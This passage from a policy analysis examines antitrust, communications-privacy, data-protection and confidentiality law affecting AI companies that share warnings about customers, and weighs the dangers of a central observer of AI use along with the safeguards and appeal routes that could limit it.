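The bill's treatment of joint refusals is less clear. Its ban on boycotts applies to the part that protects information sharing, but a separate part lets companies agree to limit the "release, deployment, use" or development of AI to reduce a listed risk, if they notify the Justice Department first. Lawyers could argue that refusing a dangerous customer is a limit on use. The sponsors evidently didn't intend that, because the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff lists boycotts among the practices that stay illegal.

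| Protection | Standing in December 2026 | Technical warning | Customer's name | Joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agency statement | Guidance only | Cyber threats | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2015 Act | Expires December 11 unless renewed | Cyber threats | Customer lists excluded | Excluded |
| 2000 guidelines | Withdrawn | None now | None now | None now |
| Joint research act | In force | Possibly, within a contractual venture | Only if the venture reasonably needs it | Excluded |
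| Schiff–Banks bill | Not enacted | Six listed risks | Probably, for a listed risk | Unclear, despite the sponsors' summary |

Congress could add power concentration to the list, but the term would be difficult to define. A loose definition would let the largest AI companies use an exemption from competition law to share information about any fast-growing firm, including one that threatened their own position, and to decide which firms had become too powerful.

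### The dispute over a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and asked the US government to help them discuss it. He wrote that officials need not attend the discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but replied that the work need not wait for an exemption or a new law.

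Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines.

The three companies are also planning a standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of US brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman reportedly told staff that the companies should set it up without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. That would put it in a weaker legal position than the brokers' regulator, which operates under a federal statute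 and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A purely private body could write testing standards with fairly little legal risk, but the risk would be much greater if its members agreed not to deal with companies that failed to meet them.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development when Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's proposals on September 12, and that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

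Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects such requests. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Three executives publicly backing a rival's essay may not meet that standard. But the complaint draws on executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Company lawyers may conclude that even asking for legal protection can look like an admission. The case concerns the pace of development, not warnings about customers, but it could make companies more nervous about both.

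The Justice Department has not announced an investigation. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said the division was monitoring information sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Stanley Woodward was in charge and offered a meeting to anyone at a leading lab who had a concern. The department was also considering new guidance.

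FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption and suspected the companies wanted protection from challengers. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies had a similar worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

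### How much the uncertainty matters

Evidence beyond Meserole's testimony also supports an antitrust exemption. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution for the lack of cooperation. A security researcher who finds a flaw may have only days to warn others, while a Justice Department review often takes months. Small companies have fewer lawyers and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so legal uncertainty probably hurts them more.

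Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article was written by the drafters of the Law Reform Institute's proposal, and it acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries also keep the companies from cooperating. Legal protection doesn't guarantee information sharing. Participation in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme collapsed while the 2015 Act was fully in force.

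A safety forum could also shelter collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had worked together on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* discusses the case as a warning for AI companies. It also reports that Roger Alford, a former Justice Department official, thinks labs could face similar accusations if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. But David Lawrence, another former official, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

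In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow the release of new AI need special protection. The most common view was that they need no exemption but that guidance would help. Two experts suggested business review letters. One of them wanted the agencies to answer promptly but warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one expert would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not give the number of respondents or their names, so the survey collects informed opinions but can't measure what the profession thinks.

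The experts were also answering a harder question than whether one company may warn another about a jailbreak. For technical warnings, the agencies could probably remove most of the doubt with a clear statement like the one from 2014, which they could issue without Congress. The case for legislation is stronger for sharing customers' names, because a federal statement can't stop a private lawsuit. An exemption could do the most damage if it covered joint refusals to serve customers, and a company that has received a good warning seldom needs a rival's agreement before it closes an account.

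### How companies limit the risk

Companies that share information without an exemption usually start by limiting what the exchange covers. Mondaq's article advises companies and their lawyers to define the collaboration tightly, keep commercially sensitive material out of it and consider whether it excludes anyone. A warning might describe the pattern of an attack but leave out the customer's name, its spending and the product it bought. The recipient can send warnings to a small security team that has no contact with sales staff. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use information serve a similar purpose.

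Many schemes put a neutral intermediary between the companies. The intermediary can remove names and prices before passing a warning on, and can record what each company received. But its involvement doesn't make an unlawful exchange lawful. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, which collects and circulates data for meat processors, of helping them raise prices and reduce output. The American Action Forum cited the recent settlement of that case as a reason for clearer guidance.

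The most important safeguard is for each company to decide alone what to do about a customer and to write down its reasons. An agreement is harder to prove if companies don't share their plans or ask about each other's.

If the holding company's subsidiaries used several providers, these precautions would remove most of the usefulness of a warning about them. The cloud host could not tell which of its thousands of corporate customers the warning concerned unless provider A included the names. But then provider A would be giving a rival a list of its customers because of purchases that may be legal.

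Under competition law, it is safer for Provider A to take its concern directly to the Justice Department or the FTC, because a company that reports to an agency on its own has made no agreement with a rival. The agency could then ask the holding company for its full list of purchases, and A would not need to know what the cloud host had seen.

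## Privacy, confidentiality and the danger of a central observer

Competition law makes it safer for provider A to report the holding company to the Justice Department than to discuss it with a rival. US communications-privacy law has almost the opposite effect, because it lets a provider give a customer's name to another company but generally not to a government agency that has made no legal demand. European data-protection law and A's own contracts restrict both kinds of disclosure. These rules make it harder for anyone to piece together what is happening across providers, but an organisation that could see everyone's AI use would hold a great deal of power.

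### US communications law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer messaging, storage or data processing to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that AI chat services probably fall under the Act, because they carry prompts over the internet and save them in a chat history.

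A provider may disclose contents if the user consents, if it receives a warrant, if it needs to protect its own rights or property, or if an emergency threatens someone's life or safety. If it comes across material by accident that appears to concern a crime, it may give that material to the police. None of these exceptions covers a lawful purchase. The Act also has no exception for civil lawsuits, so a competitor suing the holding company would have to request the prompts from that company. The Act protects names and invoices less strictly, so a provider may share them with a private company.

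By mid-2026, no court had published a decision on whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the Act. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, since courts have long treated a browser's exchange with a website as a communication even though no person is at the other end. The US government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn admits, however, that the agent may just have copied a standard form.

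A California appeals court took a narrower view in 2024, ruling that the Act didn't protect content that Snap and Meta could also use for their own business. Lawfare criticised this reading and argues that protected content includes both AI prompts and the data that businesses upload to the cloud. Under the California approach, consumer chats that a company uses for training might lose protection, while business prompts that it promises not to train on might keep it. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Act's definitions also help determine which companies must answer demands under the CLOUD Act and foreign-intelligence law. A court that excluded AI services from those definitions could therefore weaken some government powers as well as customers' privacy.

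The US Constitution adds another limit. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Chatrie v. United States that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location data from a company, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Under the older rule, people generally lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a third party, such as a bank. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) concludes that sensitive data now keeps its protection if a customer handed it over only as a by-product of using a digital service. Many AI prompts contain sensitive data shared in this way.

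The Court did not settle the limits on "reverse" searches, in which investigators ask a company which customers used a certain phrase or behaved in a certain way. A demand for the name of every customer who asked about valuing a grid software firm would be a reverse search. Customers who use several services at once may also have a weaker claim to privacy. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that a court might find little expectation of privacy in a request that passes through layers of agents and plug-ins, because so many companies can read it.

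### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people. It usually doesn't cover a German subsidiary's sales figures, but it does cover the founder's name, an employee's login details and information about anyone mentioned in a prompt.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. If a law requires a report, that obligation is enough. For a voluntary warning, the company would probably have to rely on a "legitimate interest" and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble gives preventing fraud and reporting possible crimes as examples of such interests. It is much less certain that watching for lawful purchases would qualify.

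The GDPR also stops companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A provider that collected login details to run an account would have to justify comparing them with a rival's list. For business customers, the provider is usually a "processor", which must follow the customer's instructions when handling personal data in prompts, and the holding company's subsidiaries are unlikely to instruct A to report them.

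People also have a right not to face a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or they have explicitly consented. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency Schufa was making such a decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that sent its rivals a risk score might share responsibility for the accounts those rivals closed.

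Replacing names with codes doesn't always exempt data from privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify the people behind it. But companies use private set intersection to find customers they already know, so each company can identify every match.

### Contracts, trade secrets and privilege

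In their business contracts, AI providers usually promise confidentiality, except for disclosures the law requires. A voluntary warning to a rival would fall outside that exception. The contracts are less clear about conclusions a provider draws from its customers' material. Dinneen and Vagle point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms protect "customer content", defined as inputs and outputs, and leave the status of metadata and derived information in doubt. Provider A's observation that 12 customers valued similar firms is derived information rather than an input or output, but A would take a considerable risk by relying on that distinction.

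A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The holding company's target list and the highest price it would pay for each firm probably qualify. They generally remain trade secrets if shared with an AI provider under a duty of confidentiality, but can lose that status if shared without one. US law protects an individual who confidentially tells a government official about a trade secret solely to report a suspected violation of law. This might cover an employee of A who told an official because they thought the purchases broke merger law, but it wouldn't cover telling the cloud host. The protection doesn't exempt A from the Stored Communications Act.

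Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The US work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither covered a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude about his defence. Two of the reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the conversations weren't confidential, according to Jones Day's *Defendant's Communications With Generative AI Are Not Privileged* (2026). The judge considered the question new nationwide, and the case involved a consumer tool, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026).

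Other courts have protected AI records. In June, a judge blocked a lender's subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man representing himself, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. Colorado Lawyer describes two federal cases in California in which courts protected prompts that lawyers had written to test a model, except those the plaintiffs had used in their complaints. The lobbying firm in the running example would have a weak claim to privilege, since lobbying is generally not legal advice.

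### Why companies hesitate to give records to governments

Once a company gives records to an agency, journalists and competitors can seek them through public-records requests. State AI laws deal with this risk fairly well. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption, according to IRMI, a risk-management publisher. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts unredacted safety audits and auditors' notes held by the state. The act lets a developer restrict copying and require its auditors to read documents on its premises.

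But officials in all three states may pass incident reports to other agencies. In California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while in New York this is optional. If a report reaches a federal agency, federal public-records law applies instead of the state exemption. That law protects confidential business information, but the developer might have to defend its claim of confidentiality each time someone requests the report. The state exemptions also don't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy.

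Courts can order AI companies to hand over large numbers of records. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it holds, for a copyright case brought by news organisations and others, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that the judge thought users' privacy was adequately protected because OpenAI would provide only a sample, identifying details would be removed, and a court order would restrict who could see the logs. Earlier in the same litigation, a court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

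Governments also leak confidential information. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports that banks had filed with the US Treasury. A Treasury employee went to prison for the leak, but the information about the customers named in the stories remained public.

Officials may also use the information for another purpose. In 2025, the US tax agency gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. That November, a federal judge blocked further transfers after finding them probably unlawful. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI to analyse information about Americans that it buys from data brokers or collects incidentally during foreign surveillance, all without a warrant.

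Companies that share information about cyber threats under the 2015 cybersecurity law get much broader protection, though the law doesn't cover other kinds of warning. It limits their liability, exempts what they share from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the law limits how regulators may use the information.

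The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, under Article 78 and the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies too much, because they can obstruct regulators merely by asserting secrecy, while regulators must show that a disclosure is strictly necessary. Confidentiality rules that reassure companies can therefore make it harder for an authority to combine what different companies know.

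### The case against a central observer

Civil-liberties groups object to companies storing user records, as well as to careless handling of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually ask for it. People ask chatbots about abortion pills, protests and abusive partners, and EFF expects them to stop if they think someone may be reading.

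Google's experience supports this argument. Once Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a place at a certain time, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn thinks reverse searches of AI prompts could spread in the same way, because a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find every account that entered it.

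Linking records across all providers would make such searches far more powerful. A central observer could learn which companies were planning takeovers, which officials a journalist was investigating and how an opposition party was preparing for an election. It could sell this knowledge or use it against its rivals. A government could use it to stay in power. If the AI companies ran the observer, they would be tempted to exploit what it showed them about their competitors' best customers.

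The observer's power could also grow through small, reasonable steps. Legislators might create the observer to find people making biological weapons, then extend its remit to fraud, and later to tax evasion. US officials recognised a similar danger half a century ago. Tech Policy Press' *The AI State Is a Surveillance State* quotes a report with a foreword by Caspar Weinberger, President Nixon's health secretary, which warned that computer databases could infringe basic liberties and needed special safeguards.

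This argument is very strong against a permanent database of everyone's prompts, but weaker against a system that can only answer a narrow question about a named company. Most of the proposed safeguards aim to turn the first kind of system into the second.

### What the safeguards can do

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, suggests using narrow triggers, so that automated systems scan only for set signs of catastrophic misuse and police can't use the results for anything else. This would keep most conversations out of the system, though legislators could widen the triggers later. It would not suit the holding company, because a trigger that covered ordinary acquisitions would hardly be narrow.

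The US Constitution may also limit how triggers work. Companies must report child abuse material they find, and courts have upheld this duty partly because it doesn't require companies to search for the material. If a law made providers search every customer's prompts, a court might treat the providers as government agents and require warrants. But companies that only have to report what they find may choose not to look, as de Mello Barreto notes.

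Private set intersection would remove the need for a central database of names. However, it would still reveal shared customers, and a dishonest member could learn more by padding its list.

Separate custody of keys means encrypting the records and splitting the key between organisations. Suppose the key is the digit 7. One custodian gets a random digit, such as 9, and the other gets 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and the last digit is 7. Neither can work out the key alone. Real keys are far longer but can be split in the same way. Splitting the key protects against a single thief or corrupt official, but not against custodians who cooperate. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones, with the keys split between the Commerce and Treasury departments. Both departments answered to the president, so the split offered little protection against the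 White House.

Court approval would make an investigator justify each search to someone outside the agency, which should prevent many searches made without specific grounds for suspicion. But judges can approve too much, as when a secret US court for years authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never permitted this.

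Deletion dates reduce what a thief can steal or a later government can misuse. They don't help if a court orders a company to keep the data for a lawsuit. Deletion also destroys evidence of patterns that develop slowly, such as the valuations at provider A.

Independent audits can reveal abuse that nobody reported, but usually after it has happened. According to a court opinion released in 2023, Justice Department reviews found that FBI staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches of a foreign-intelligence database. Those reviews led to tighter rules.

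These safeguards work better together because someone who wanted to misuse the system would have to defeat several institutions at once. None of them would stop a government that controlled the courts, the custodians and the auditors, and such a government would have the most use for a central observer.

### Customers flagged by mistake

Banking shows what can happen when a company wrongly suspects its customers. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. Many of those closures were probably justified, and the totals don't show how many were mistakes. But banks often can't explain a closure, because telling a customer about a suspicion report may be a crime, and customers can't correct a report they don't know about. US banks face a similar ban on disclosure.

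Shared databases can spread one bank's mistake to others. HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, saying only that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database that most large banks consult, had listed it under terrorism. World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. HSBC never confirmed that the listing had caused the closure.

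Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, runs a database to which members reported more than 421,000 cases in 2024. A fraud marker against a person can stay visible to other members for six years. Members aren't supposed to reject someone because of a marker alone, but people with markers often struggle to open accounts. They can ask to see their record and can challenge it, first with the company that filed it and eventually with an outside ombudsman.

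AI customers have fewer established ways to challenge a flag. Providers already refer some worrying conversations to the police, but their criteria, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. Anthropic may also keep a safety score for years after it deletes the flagged conversation, so a customer might be unable to prove that the score was wrong.

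A business that loses one AI provider can usually move to another. But if all the providers act on the same warning, a software company whose product depends on their models could be out of business within days. Each provider should investigate for itself before closing an account, and a sender that discovers its warning was wrong should have to notify every recipient.

US credit-reporting law offers a useful model for notice and appeal. A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied it. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. The law protects consumers and not companies, so the 12 subsidiaries would need a new law. Keeping a warning secret is harder to justify for them than for suspected money launderers, because a company that has bought its competitors legally can't quickly undo the purchases or hide its ownership.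 A provider could generally tell the company about a warning straight away.

### Partnerships between European banks

The EU has written detailed rules for companies that share suspicions about customers. From July 10, 2027, Article 75 of its anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks and other covered businesses form "partnerships for information sharing" with one another and with authorities. They may share information only about higher-risk customers and only where strictly necessary to meet their legal duties, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank Remarks on Combatting Financial Crime*. Financial supervisors and data-protection authorities must together check each partnership before it starts. A bank must also make its own assessment of the information before using it to refuse or drop a customer.

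These limits came after the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, objected to earlier drafts that let private companies share customers' data, according to Vixio's *'Serious Concerns' About New Money Laundering Regulation, Says EU Data Protection Watchdog*. The board is now working with the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority on guidelines for the partnerships. It plans to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027, so it is too early to know how well the limits work.

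In 2020, five Dutch banks founded a broader scheme, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, to search their business customers' payments together, using codes in place of names. It could look for patterns that no single bank could see, but it examined all those customers, not just the risky ones. The banks began winding it down in 2024 because the new EU law would not allow monitoring on that scale.

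Singapore chose a more centralised design. Since April 2024, six large banks have been able to exchange information through COSMIC, a platform run by the country's central bank, but only about customers who show a set number of warning signs. This gives the central bank a view of those customers across banks. It expects the banks to let a customer explain before they end the relationship.

AI companies could copy parts of both designs, for example by letting members ask one another only about corporate groups that had passed a spending threshold. But the "strictly necessary" test would be hard to meet. A competition authority can demand the list of purchases from the holding company, so it would struggle to explain why AI providers also had to exchange their customers' records.

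### The holding company's business secrets

The law treats each of the records on the holding company differently, depending on who holds them and who wants them.

| Disclosure | Main obstacles | What would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| A gives the cloud host the subsidiaries' names | Contract and competition law; GDPR for any people named | The subsidiaries' consent, if the exchange doesn't restrict competition |
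| A gives the Justice Department the names | Stored Communications Act and contract | A subpoena |
| A gives the Justice Department the valuations | Stored Communications Act, contract and trade-secret law | Consent, or a warrant based on evidence of a crime |
| The lobbying firm gives an authority its drafts | Its duty of confidentiality; privilege for any legal advice | A legal demand for whatever isn't privileged |
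| The holding company gives an authority its own files | Privilege | The authority's ordinary investigative powers |

The valuations are the hardest to get from A. Merger law is civil, so a purchase that breaks it isn't normally a crime that would justify a warrant. The Federal Trade Commission can't obtain criminal warrants. An agency that wants to know why the company bought each firm would therefore have to request the documents from the company, even if A still had copies.

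A could tell the Justice Department, without naming anyone, that someone seems to be buying up firms that maintain grid software. The department could then look up who owned those firms and question the buyer under its own powers. But A would know this only from its customers' prompts, and the Stored Communications Act defines "contents" to include the substance or meaning of a communication. Even a one-sentence tip might therefore break the law, and no court has decided whether it would.
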